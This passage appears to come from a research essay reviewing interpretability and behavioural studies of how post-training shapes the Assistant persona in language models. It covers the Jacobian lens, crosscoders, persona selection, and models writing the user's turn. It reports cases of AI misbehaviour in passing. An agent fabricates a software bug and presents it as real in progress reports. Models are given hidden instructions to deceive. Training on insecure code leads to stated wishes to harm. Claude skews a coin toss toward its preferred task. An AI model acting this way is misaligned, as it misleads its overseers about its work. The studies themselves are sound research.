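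The new labels affected what the models wrote about the error much more than how often they solved the problem. When the claim appeared only in their own reasoning, Qwen and Llama still gave the right final answer to 77% and 70% of the arithmetic problems, usually without mentioning the mistake. The other labels didn't change these figures significantly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check the claim but haven't learned to treat a passage of their own reasoning as a separate statement that they can reject. They attribute this to training that rewards responses to outside messages much more than comments on the model's own reasoning.

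They also ran the test in reverse, on problems the models had solved correctly. Qwen adopted the false claim in 83% of cases when the claim appeared in its own thoughts, but in at most 3% when the claim had an outside label. An instruction to treat the memory block as true and not verify it raised the rate for the outside label to 70%. In the prize game in Ortega and colleagues, a model should instead give less weight to its own words than to reports from outside.

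In the experiment, though, the researchers wrote all the false claims and placed them where the model's thoughts would be. The results therefore concern text labeled as the model's own, whoever wrote it. They may also not hold for newer models, since all nine date from 2024 or 2025. In a smaller follow-up, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, corrected every claim, wherever it appeared.

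Chen and colleagues didn't test base models, so the results don't show how much of the effect comes from assistant training. A base model might also be more likely to dispute a claim when Ann makes it than when it appears in Bob's private notes, because people often write that way. Running the same test before and after post-training would show whether training created the difference or only attached it to new labels.

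### Is the Assistant one more character?

Even if the network processes the assistant's turn differently, it might still model the Assistant as one character among many. Marks and colleagues hold this view in their persona selection model, which adds to the simulator view of a pretrained network that post-training refines its representation of one character. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply in that situation.

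They use this idea to explain why training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people. Suppose that, before training, the network gives a 10% probability to a malicious Assistant and 90% to a well-meaning one. A malicious assistant inserts security holes without being asked half the time, and a well-meaning one does so 1% of the time. After one such example, the probability of malice is

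0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.85

If the user had asked for insecure code, both assistants would have been likely to write it, so the probability would have stayed near 10%. In line with this, researchers have found that a model doesn't become broadly malicious if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code.

The persona selection model also predicts that training on ordinary statements about the Assistant can change its behaviour. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

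Such results show that what a network has learned about characters can shape the Assistant, but they don't rule out other influences. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether there are any. In what they call the operating system view, an assistant model is still a simulator in janus's sense, and all goal-directed behaviour comes from its characters. The view at the other extreme is that the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and might stop doing so.

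An intermediate view is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate a knowledgeable person, Alice, who lies about the Games. Or it might learn to switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Games come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither Alice nor Bob lies. The deception comes from the switching mechanism, so someone who studied only the characters would miss its source.

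Marks and colleagues expect post-training mostly to reuse existing characters, because the pretrained network can already simulate agents with many different goals. They think this could change as developers use more reinforcement learning, which can produce goal-directed systems without any human examples, as it has for chess and Go. They consider the strictest version of their view somewhat too strong for the evidence. In that version, post-training only updates the network's estimate of who is speaking.

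David Chalmers objects to calling this role-play. In a Twitter debate quoted in the blog post *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, he wrote that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". He thinks role-playing and realizing differ in behaviour and function. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds proposed the idea of role-play in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) as a way to describe chatbots in everyday psychological terms without attributing to them human qualities they lack. On their account, when a chatbot seems deceptive or self-aware, it may be playing a character with those qualities.

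Jack Lindsey replied to Chalmers with the example of a transcript in which a character called John F. Kennedy is asked his date of birth and answers that he was born in 1917. The model can write Kennedy's line by the same process it uses to write the Assistant's. It would be odd to say that the model realises Kennedy by doing so, and if it only realises its own conception of Kennedy, that sounds very much like role-play. Lindsey asked what makes the Assistant different.

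One answer he considered is that post-training breaks the symmetry between the Assistant and other characters. He said this was an empirical question and that much of the evidence so far is against such a break. The other answer is that Kennedy existed independently of the model and the Assistant never did, so the model has no original to imitate, and its conception of the Assistant may simply be the Assistant. This answer doesn't require different machinery, though, and it would apply equally to a character the model invented for a story.

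In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that users talk to virtual entities that are tied to the memory of a particular conversation and have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". He distinguishes these entities from the network and its hardware. If they are distinct, he can agree with Lindsey that the network handles many characters in the same way and still deny that the Assistant is a role.

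The two descriptions suggest different behaviour. An actor has his own beliefs and aims, which affect what he does when he leaves the role. If a model role-plays the Assistant in this sense, we would expect a stable set of aims behind several of its characters, or aims that appear when it stops playing any of them. If it realises the Assistant, we would expect the Assistant's own beliefs and desires to best predict what the system does in a conversation. The operating system view predicts much the same, so experiments could do little to decide between that view and Chalmers's.

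*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* gives a different reason for treating the Assistant as special, which is that it describes the system producing the text more accurately than other characters do. The real Kennedy could sign a cheque or walk across a room. If a model represented itself as Kennedy, the world's responses would soon conflict with that description, and so would its knowledge of every common programming language. A model that represents itself as an AI assistant will encounter users, code interpreters and memory files, which fit the description.

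The post accepts that developers choose many of the Assistant's traits, such as its name. But it argues that a model has other sources of information about itself, including what people have written about language models and the results of its own actions during reinforcement learning. Where such evidence exists, it should make the model's picture of itself more accurate. The post predicts that it would be fairly difficult to tell a model it was Kennedy, train it extensively on programming tasks, and end up with a system that believed it was a president living in the 1960s.

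The persona selection model seems to make the same prediction, because a character who writes fluent Python is unlikely to be the historical Kennedy. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks might also not change the name the system uses, since a system that calls itself Kennedy could earn just as much reward for working code. So the experiment might not show whether feedback favours accurate self-models or characters who are good at the task.

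According to the post, similar internal representations wouldn't settle the question either. If a man called Joe Smith comes to believe he is Jesus, his brain will probably still represent the world in much the same way, except for whom it represents as himself. One commenter objected that the argument conflates the network with the character. A network could contain accurate information about language models and still continue Kennedy's lines as well as the Assistant's. It would only need to predict that a rational Kennedy, faced with a code interpreter, would conclude that something strange was going on.

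According to the post, the difference is most likely to appear in how accurately a model predicts its own behaviour. Researchers could train two copies of a model identically on the same tasks, except that one is trained under the Assistant's name and the other under Kennedy's, and ask each to estimate its chance of solving a new problem before trying it. The estimates should be about equally accurate if the two names are just labels for characters, but Kennedy's should be less accurate if the Assistant is the better self-model.

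## Comparing base and post-trained models from the inside

Researchers can look for special treatment of the Assistant by giving the same text to a base model and its post-trained version, then comparing their activations. Because the tokens are identical, any difference beyond rounding must come from post-training.

Under the loss mask, training shapes the activations at the user's tokens only to help with the reply, so a post-trained model could start preparing its reply there. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked at Anthropic, where they could compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. They cite earlier evidence that post-trained models store their intended replies at the user's tokens more than base models do.

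### The Jacobian lens

In the last layer of a network, multiplying the activation vector by a fixed matrix, W_U, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. In earlier layers the same multiplication often gives nonsense, because the information isn't yet in the form used in the last layer. The Jacobian lens estimates what an earlier activation would contribute to the final scores.

To build the lens for layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. At each position t, they calculated how a tiny change in the activation vector would change the last layer's vectors at that position and at every later one. Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian. The researchers averaged these tables over all the positions and texts:

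J_ℓ = average of ∂h_{final,t'} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}, for t' ≥ t

To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix and then treat the result as if it came from the last layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here "norm" is a rescaling step the network normally applies before W_U. The output is a ranked list of the words the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later.

Averaging reduces effects that are specific to one text. Suppose a small push along one direction raises the score of "France" by 3 in a text about capital cities and has no effect in nine other texts. Its average effect is 0.3. A push along another direction that raises the score by 1 in all ten texts has an average effect of 1, so the lens associates "France" mainly with the second direction.

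The lists contain things the model can report. In one test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was high on the list. When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" direction in the activations with the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the activations that can be formed by adding up a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. This part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but it strongly influences what the model reports. The researchers split the activation vectors for various concepts into a J-space part, with 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping one concept's J-space part for another's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder with a change of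 the same size. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of consciousness, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once.

The lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and shows the next token in the last few. The comparisons below use the layers in between. The base model has a J-space too, so pretraining alone is enough to produce one.

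### Reactions during the user's turn

In one example, a user reports taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and adds that all the pain is gone. The lens gave these words at "is", well before the user had asked for anything:

| | 1,000 mg | 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | pain, now, feels | pain, now, feels |
| **Post-trained model** | safely, safe, maximum | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |

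The base model's words fit the sentence it is reading, while the post-trained model's words fit the reply the Assistant will need to give. Sofroniew and colleagues had found their "terrified" vector active on a similar message. Comparing the two models suggests that at least part of such a reaction comes from post-training.

To check that this wasn't just a lucky example, Gurnee and colleagues wrote three small sets of prompts. In nine of the prompts, the user mentions a recent death while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. They chose "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy" as signs of a reaction. For each token, they took the median rank of these words across the middle layers, then recorded the best rank in the user's message and the best in the reply.

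Both models wrote similar condolences, and the words were at the top of the list in both during the reply. During the user's message, the words were at or near the top more often in the post-trained model than in the base model. Ten prompts about hazards, such as sanding old paint without a respirator, showed the same pattern for words like "toxic". Seven prompts that asked the model to choose something from a category without revealing it yet also showed this pattern. In those seven, the post-trained model's eventual choice was typically already high on the list while the model read the instruction.

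The seven prompts with a withheld answer are especially useful because the model's own answer determined which word to look for, whereas the researchers chose the words in the other two sets. All three sets are small. A sign test would reach significance at the usual 5% level only if at least eight of the nine bereavement prompts, or all seven with a withheld answer, favoured the post-trained model. How often this happens in ordinary conversation is even less certain, because the researchers wrote all 26 prompts to provoke a reaction.

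A word's absence from the list also doesn't show that the base model lacks the information. In another experiment, the post-trained model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" never appeared on the list. When the researchers asked the model when the events took place, "past" appeared while it was reading the same passage. The base model might likewise encode that 8,000 mg is dangerous without being ready to output a word for it.

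This difference may mean that post-training changed the model's default task, from continuing a message to answering it, more than it changed the underlying mechanisms. Researchers could test this by adding a question about whether the dose is safe before the Tylenol message in the base model's prompt. If "dangerous" then appeared at the same word as in the post-trained model, the base model would already have the mechanisms, and post-training would mainly have made their use automatic.

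### Is the loss mask responsible?

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that post-training frees the activations at the user's tokens because the model no longer needs to predict the user's next word. None of their experiments isolates this cause. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning and repeatedly shows the network the same character's replies. Either could lead the network to prepare a reply early, even if the user's words still counted towards the loss.

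Another of their experiments does show that training on later text can change what the lens shows at earlier tokens. They interrupted 10,000 of Claude Haiku 4.5's attempts at various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with a few paragraphs on the ethical principles that applied. They computed the loss only on the reflection. When they then tested the model without asking it to reflect, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" ranked higher in the lens's lists than before, while the model was reading the prompt.

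The model's behaviour changed too. In one test, the transcript showed an agent that had fabricated a software bug, and the model had to write a progress report. Reports were scored from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), and the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the average back to 0.22. In a second test, which gave the model a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

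Masked training could put the Assistant's reactions into the user's turn in the same way. But the experiment had no comparison in which the earlier text also counted towards the loss. Researchers could make that comparison by training two copies of a base model on the same conversations, one with the usual mask and one with the loss also computed on the user's words, as Shi and colleagues did with Llama-2-7B. If the mask is responsible, reaction words should appear earlier in the masked copy. Outsiders can't repeat the Claude comparison, but they could run this one, because Gurnee and colleagues have published code for the lens that works on open models.

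### When the Assistant acts out of character

The same lens shows differences within the assistant's own turn. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model system prompts to play one of 40 characters, including a demon, a poet and a parent. They also used 12 long transcripts, written by another model, in which the Assistant gradually stops behaving like Claude. At the word "Assistant" that opens a turn, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in both settings. This didn't happen when the system prompt identified the assistant as Claude, and neither word ever ranked high in the base model on the same transcripts. "Disclaimer" didn't occur in any of the transcripts, so the model wasn't repeating a word it had just read.

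The researchers interpret this as a sign that the post-trained model keeps track of the fact that it is playing someone other than Claude. A simpler explanation is that assistant models learn to attach disclaimers to fiction, and the lens picks up "disclaimer" because it measures how ready the model is to say a word. Having Claude write a story while remaining Claude could separate the two explanations. If "disclaimer" appeared there too, the signal would be a response to fiction rather than to a change of character.

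In a second experiment, the researchers first asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no obviously correct answer, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. When it had a clear preference, they prefilled the Assistant's reply with the other option. Right after "Option A" or "Option B", the word "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the post-trained model's readouts and much more weakly in the base model's.

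The model almost never expressed this objection. In 88% of cases it went on to argue for the option it had not preferred, and in 11% it ended its turn. In the one remaining case it backed away from the choice, but only by saying that it had no preferences.

The signal was also much weaker in three control conditions, which prefilled the option the model preferred, a factual error (such as the wrong capital city), or an implausible choice by someone else (such as a cost-of-living campaigner who wants higher food prices). The errors and implausible choices did produce other conflict words, such as "false" and "although", in both models. The post-trained model also objected to them in its output. It argued for the wrong answer in only 3% of cases and otherwise nearly always corrected itself or stopped. So it can contradict text in its own turn, but it didn't do so when the prefilled text went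 against its preferences.

This is some of the best evidence that post-training gives the Assistant's preferences a status that other people's preferences lack. But the campaigner's choice contradicts a description in the text, while the Assistant's choice contradicts a preference that exists only in the network's weights. The campaigner also isn't the current speaker. A closer control would train a model to give a named character certain preferences, then prefill that character's turn with the opposite choice. If "BUT" appeared just as strongly, the signal would apply to whichever character was speaking, not just the Assistant.

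In the most speculative of these experiments, the model had to copy a sentence without thinking about a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both the base and the post-trained model copied the sentence perfectly, but the forbidden concept nearly always appeared in both models' readouts. Across 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of the post-trained model's trials, compared with 17% of the base model's, and "damn" appeared in 82%, compared with 30%. These words never appeared when the model was told to think about the concept.

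Gurnee and colleagues point out that the instruction itself could produce words such as "damn", whether or not the model fails. These words therefore don't establish that the post-trained model notices its failure. The models almost always failed, so there were hardly any successes for comparison. Researchers could create some by removing the forbidden concept's direction while the model copies the sentence. If "damn" still appeared, it would be a response to the instruction rather than to failure.

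Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the base model's J-space doesn't favour any point of view, and that post-training gives it the Assistant's. The second claim has more support than the first. Most of the tests checked for words that the Assistant in particular would be likely to think of, so they could easily miss a base model's reactions from some other point of view. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to say what such a point of view would look like.

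### How much the base model already had

Most of what makes the Assistant different from other characters seems to come from pretraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to play 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost". For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, producing 1,200 replies. They discarded the replies that didn't express the role and averaged the activations over the remaining ones. This gave one vector per role, or two if the model sometimes played the role while still identifying as an AI.

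They then looked for the main patterns of variation among these vectors. In all three models, the strongest pattern had fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, at one end and roles such as "evaluator" and "reviewer" at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the end, 3% of the way in from the nearer extreme. On the other leading patterns it was somewhere in the middle, between 27% and 50% from the nearer extreme. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as

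a = (average activation as the default Assistant) − (average across fully played roles)

This direction was similar to the strongest pattern, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of every model.

One of the models, Gemma 2 27B, has a public base version. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on this version, using replies that the post-trained version had written, and found nearly identical main patterns. Vocabulary alone could explain part of this result, as Barenholtz argued about emotions, because both networks processed the same texts, and a bard and an engineer use different words.

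A steering experiment by Lu and colleagues gives better evidence. They took the axis from post-trained models and added it to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The base models then completed phrases such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose, and the speakers described themselves as kinder and more helpful. The axis therefore already affected characters in the base models, but it mostly brought out helpful humans. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training adds further associations to these existing characters, such as being an AI.

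Post-training also holds the model to this character only loosely. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three post-trained models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it when a user needed emotional support or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the user's last message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. When the researchers pushed Qwen 3 32B away from the Assistant and told it that it was an economist, it wrote that it had been born in São Paulo.

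This is consistent with the Tylenol result, because the two studies measured different tokens. Lu and colleagues averaged activations over the words of replies to study which character is speaking. Gurnee and colleagues read activations during the user's message to test whether the network is already preparing the Assistant's response. A network could use the same machinery to represent the Assistant and a poet, and still prepare the Assistant's response by default during the user's message.

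Other evidence suggests that post-trained models still track text that they only read. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) compares three pairs of base and post-trained Qwen models with up to about 4 billion parameters. The models read a stream of tokens from a process with hidden states. Predicting such a stream well requires a belief state, a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. The best R² for the belief state, meaning the largest share of its variation that a linear probe or similar readout explained, changed by at most 0.05 after post-training.

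Part of the belief state matters only for tokens after the next one. This part also remained readable, with scores changing by at most 0.06 apart from three exceptions in the smallest model. If post-training had made the networks stop modelling their input, the scores should have fallen more. The stream had no speakers, though, so the result doesn't show that the networks still model users in as much detail.

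Belief states could persist even if the Assistant's reactions filled most of the J-space, because the J-space is a small part of the activations and the rest of the network could still model the user in a form the lens doesn't detect. The lens also has only one direction per vocabulary token, so it shows "blackmail" as the fragment "black" and can't show how the words on a list relate to one another. For example, "dangerous" might belong to the Assistant's view of the dose or to its estimate of what the user believes.

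### Roles and story characters

If post-training gave the Assistant its own machinery, that machinery might switch off when the model plays someone else. *Many Are My Names* tests this in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small post-trained model. The researchers collected 42,500 short replies in which the model answered as the default Assistant, as one of four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or as the author of a story. They looked for sparse-autoencoder features on the words "you" and "I" and on the five tokens between the user's message and the reply.

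The personas shared much more with the Assistant than the story characters did. At layer 17, for instance, 44 of the selected features were present in both the Assistant and role-play settings, but only 7 in both the Assistant and story settings. The features that make speakers more like the Assistant were active in all three settings at layer 9, but those selected at layers 17 and 22 were inactive in stories. A persona therefore seems to be the Assistant with additions, whereas a story character is more independent of it. The paper reports that its main findings also held for Llama-3.1-8B.

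These numbers probably exaggerate the separation. Before counting, the researchers discarded features that were about equally active in every setting, which removed much of what all speakers might share. About 60% of the features found only in stories disappeared when the model continued a story instead of starting one, so they had more to do with beginning a story than with its characters. The study didn't include a base model, so it can't show which features post-training created.

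Four features at layer 9 could interrupt a persona and bring back the Assistant, which would then comment on how to play the role. In longer conversations, three of them did this even after the persona had spoken, but only if the researchers activated the feature during at least part of a user's message. This fits well with the reactions that Gurnee and colleagues found in the user's turn, and it suggests that the network may determine which character will reply while it is still processing the user's message. The same could be true of role-play in a base model, which researchers could test by steering the model during Ann's line and checking what kind of character Bob turns out to be.

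### New features and the template tokens

A crosscoder compares a base model and its chat version feature by feature. It works like a sparse autoencoder, but researchers train it on the activations of both networks at once. For a text x, each feature j has one strength f_j(x) and two directions, one for each network:

h_base(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,base + b_base

h_chat(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,chat + b_chat

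The b terms are constants. If the chat model uses a feature and the base model doesn't, the base direction should have a length near zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this with a score based on the two lengths:

Δ = ½ [1 + (|d_chat| − |d_base|) / max(|d_chat|, |d_base|)]

A feature with a length of 2 in both the base and chat models scores 0.5, which counts as shared. If its length is 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, it scores 0.975. Scores above 0.9 count as chat-only.

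The first crosscoders found many chat-only features, but Minder and colleagues show that most were artefacts rather than concepts created by post-training. These crosscoders penalised the length of each direction, so training could reduce a feature's base direction to zero if the feature contributed only a little to the base model. They could also describe one concept with different features in the two networks, which made an old concept look new. The researchers therefore used a method that limits how many features can be active at once and doesn't directly penalise length. Most of the chat-only features it found in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B really were specific to the chat model.

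Several of these features concern the Assistant's role, such as refusing harmful requests or noticing that a user has said something false. One responds to questions about personal experience. Its activation reached 57.1 for "When were you scared?" and 15.7 for "When are people scared?", so the chat model distinguishes questions about itself from similar questions about people in general.

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens. To test whether these tokens matter for behaviour, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two networks. They took the middle-layer activations from the chat model at template tokens and from the base model everywhere else, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on them. They then measured how far the hybrid's next-token distributions were from the chat model's.

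Replacing only the template activations did as well as, or slightly better than, adding the more chat-specific half of the top-ranked features at every token. Those features closed about half of the gap between the two networks over the first nine scored tokens of the reply. The scoring left out the reply's very first token, which the hybrid would have got right almost automatically. The start of a reply matters most because the gap was more than three times as large there as over the whole reply.

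The template tokens therefore carry much of the difference between the two models, but they may not be a self-contained switch. By the middle layer, attention has already brought information from the user's message to the markers that follow it, so the chat model's activations there may include reactions it formed earlier. The base model has also probably had little or no practice with these markers, so some of the new features may only reflect learning what the markers mean. Crosscoder results can't show whether post-training created a feature or only changed when an existing one becomes active. The results also come from a small model with about 2 billion parameters, and mainly from one layer.

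In the Tylenol comparison, Gurnee and colleagues showed which words the lens finds during the user's message, but not how much the reply depends on them. The hybrid method could also settle this if researchers took the chat model's activations only at the user's tokens, and the base model's at the template and reply tokens. If the hybrid then answered much more like the chat model, changes in how the network processes the user's message would be helping to produce the Assistant's reply.

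## Behavioural tests: an assistant model writes the user's turn

To test whether an assistant model still predicts people, a researcher can end the input with the user's header instead of the assistant's and let the model continue. This doesn't require looking at the model's activations. If assistant training leaves the model's predictions of the user intact, the model should write messages that a person could plausibly send, and their content shouldn't depend on what the Assistant would prefer.

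Assistant models often fail this test, for at least three possible reasons. The Assistant's preferences or habits might leak into the forecast of the user. The network might have lost some of its ability to predict people, since the loss mask no longer corrects its errors on the user's words. Or the input might be so unlike anything in post-training that the output reveals little about how the model predicts people elsewhere. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors:

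| Explanation | Kind of error | Where it should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Leans towards what the Assistant wants or would say | Wherever the Assistant and the user would differ |
| Decay | Poor forecasts of people, with no particular lean | In every format, perhaps even after retraining |
| Unfamiliar input | Confused or out-of-place text | Mainly in unusual formats and contexts |

Leakage would suggest that the two speakers share machinery, because a trait trained into one speaker would have appeared in the other's words. Neither decay nor a perfect score would show whether the machinery is shared, since either result could occur with shared or separate machinery.

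### A coin toss with a preferred result

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between two tasks. If the coin lands heads, the Assistant has to calculate the probability of rolling a total of 7 with two dice. If it lands tails, the Assistant has to write a program that calculates how to do the most harm by putting toxic chemicals in a city's water supply. The message stops just before the user reports the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

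The result generally held across 50 versions of the prompt. The researchers took five of the model's most preferred tasks and five of its least preferred, according to Anthropic's earlier measurements, then paired them in every combination and assigned heads to each task in turn. The post-trained model generally gave the coin result that led to its preferred task a much higher probability than the other. Its base model typically gave each result about 50%. Swapping the sides rules out a habit of writing "heads", and the base model's even split shows that the bias came from post-training.

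The lean towards heads is also large. In the formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting probabilities, even odds become 88 to 1 if one reply's reward is higher than the other's by β ln 88, or about 4.5β, where β is the penalty's weight. The forecast therefore looks as if developers had rewarded the user for getting heads, although training doesn't normally reward the user's words.

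Decay alone can't explain this pattern. A network that had become bad at predicting coin reports might predict one side too often or drift into irrelevant words, but swapping the tasks wouldn't change which side it predicted more often. Marks and colleagues note that post-training gives the model hardly any experience of writing in the user's turn. That may be why nothing corrected the error, but it doesn't explain why the error favours the Assistant.

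It is less clear what leaks, because the task the model likes less in the published example is harmful. A general reluctance to produce text that leads to harm could have the same effect as a preference about which task to do. Repeating the test with two harmless tasks, one of which the model finds more interesting, would distinguish between these explanations.

Marks and colleagues interpret the result in three ways, each based on a different view of whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. On the "shoggoth" view, the network itself has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. On a "narrative" view, it has learned to predict stories in which events tend to go the way the Assistant would like. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to other text the network generates, perhaps including every character's lines. They don't think the result does much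 to favour one of these views over the others, but it does count against the strictest form of the operating system view, in which a post-trained network is still purely a predictor.

The last reading doesn't fully explain the result, because a user who shared the Assistant's dislike of the harmful task still couldn't make a fair coin land heads. He could only lie about the toss or toss again. The narrative reading doesn't require him to do either, since an author who wants a happy ending can decide how the coin lands. Researchers could test this by having a narrator or a computer's random-number generator report the result. If the bias towards heads disappeared, the model would probably have been predicting a user who misreports the toss. If it remained, it would seem to affect the whole scene.

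### The user's next message

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested whole messages rather than the single word tested by the coin toss. They gave 11 open models questions from standard benchmarks, let each model answer, and then had the same model write the user's next message. Another language model judged whether this message was a genuine follow-up, meaning it reacted to something specific in the conversation. On the samples that people also labelled, the judge agreed with them 90.5% of the time.

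At a temperature of zero, the models rarely wrote genuine follow-ups, and models that were better at answering the questions didn't write more follow-ups. Among eight Qwen3.5 models, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 41.6% for the smallest to 96.8% for the largest, but the rate of genuine follow-ups to those problems never exceeded 1.0%.

Raising the temperature to 1 increased the follow-up rate for some models. Qwen3.5-27B's rate rose from zero to 22.0% on the maths problems, and from 1.5% to 35.9% on a set of difficult science questions. Temperature 1 is the fairer test of prediction because the software samples from the probabilities the model predicts. Suppose a model gives a 20% probability to repeating the user's original question and divides the other 80% among dozens of sensible messages, each with a different first word and a probability below 5%. Greedy decoding will repeat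 the question every time, even though a sensible message is more likely.

So the near-zero rates at a temperature of zero are weak evidence that the ability has decayed. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe it as latent in models like Qwen3.5-27B. They found less sign of it in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which wrote follow-ups to only 0.1% of the maths problems even at a temperature of 1. But the smaller gpt-oss-20b reached 47% on the science questions, so the result depends on the topic as well as the model.

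It is unclear how high the rate should be, because someone who has just received the right answer to a school maths problem may have nothing to add. They might leave or ask about something else, and the scoring counts a new question as a failure. The study also has no base models for comparison, so we can't conclude from the rates alone that post-training removed anything.

The kinds of failure are more informative. Across all benchmarks, the Qwen3.5 models repeated the user's question in 78.5% of cases. The gpt-oss models repeated or continued the assistant's answer in 70.2%. GLM-4.7, from another developer, most often planned how to answer the question, as an assistant might (43.0%). In one example, gpt-oss-120b opened its channel for working notes inside the user's turn and checked that the answer had no more than six steps.

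The gpt-oss and GLM failures look like the Assistant's habits leaking into the user's turn, though a model that didn't recognise an unfamiliar change of role would write much the same thing. Qwen's failure fits this second explanation better. If most of its training conversations consisted of one question and one answer, a user's header would nearly always have come before an opening question, so the model might well repeat the question already in the context. Shekkizhar and colleagues couldn't check this because the developers haven't released their post-training data. They accept that such training could explain the low rates, but see it as a reason why the models lack awareness of what users do next, not as a flaw in the test.

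To test whether the models could react to an answer at all, they cut off roughly the last quarter of it. On the maths problems, follow-ups rose from 1.0% to 55.0% for GLM-4.7 and from zero to 24.2% for gpt-oss-120b. A typical message was "Complete your answer." This suggests that these two models had not completely lost the ability to write as a user, since they could do so when the context gave the user an obvious reason to speak. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at zero. Ending an answer with a question such as "What do you think?" also had little effect on this model, changing only 6.3% of its messages on one benchmark.

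Qwen3.5-2B wrote genuine follow-ups in only 1% to 2% of cases on two of the benchmarks, but in 36.7% of cases when it continued real conversations about health in which a person had replied. The ability to predict users therefore seems to depend heavily on context, as one would expect if unfamiliar input caused many of the failures.

The best evidence for shared machinery in this study comes from further training. Shekkizhar and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 examples of longer conversations, all based on 200 maths problems, and computed the loss only on the assistant's turns. Genuine follow-ups rose from 1.0% to 48.0% on an instruction-following benchmark and from 2.0% to 46.0% on the science questions. The loss did not measure the quality of the user's messages, so training to improve the assistant's replies must have improved the user's messages too.

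So few examples on one subject are unlikely to have taught the model from scratch how users write. They may have made an existing ability easier to trigger, or just weakened the tendency to copy the question. The training also lowered accuracy on the school maths problems from 62.9% to 40.3%. A version with reinforcement learning raised accuracy slightly, to 67.4%, but brought the rate of follow-ups on the two benchmarks to only about 10%.

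Informal trials with two other open models, using a few prompts and no scoring, give a similarly mixed impression. Qwen 3 32B continued a request in broken English in much the same style, perhaps a little more fluently. It continued a violent plan more readily in the user's turn than in its own, although it turned the user's intention into curiosity. It also put phrases from its usual reasoning, such as "Hmm", in the user's messages. Gemma 4 31B did much worse. After "I have a problem. I", it kept repeating the word "own", and after "I have a problem." it began offering help as the Assistant.

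Such behaviour bears on whether post-training makes the Assistant a privileged persona, one that the network processes differently from all others. In fairly modest forms of privilege, the Assistant could be unusually stable or have its own mechanisms. In stronger forms, it affects text that isn't its own. Qwen's "Hmm" would be overgeneralisation, in which the Assistant's style spreads to other speakers. Gemma's repetition looks like vestigial regression, a loss of competence outside the assistant's turn. The coin toss may be agentic spillover, in which the Assistant's aims shape what someone else says. A network could also monopolise resources for the Assistant by preparing its reply while reading the user's turn, as the Tylenol example suggests. A few unscored examples can't establish any of these effects, and Gemma's failures might only reflect an unfamiliar input.

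### Training a model to be the user

If unfamiliar input were the whole problem, enough training on user turns should remove it. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used 343,951 real conversations between people and ChatGPT to train Llama base models to write the users' messages rather than the assistant's. Each model received a one-line summary of what the user wanted and learned to write the next message or end the conversation.

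They compared the larger of these models, UserLM-8b, with several assistant models that they had instructed to play a user. These are the results for GPT-4o, with figures for real people where available:

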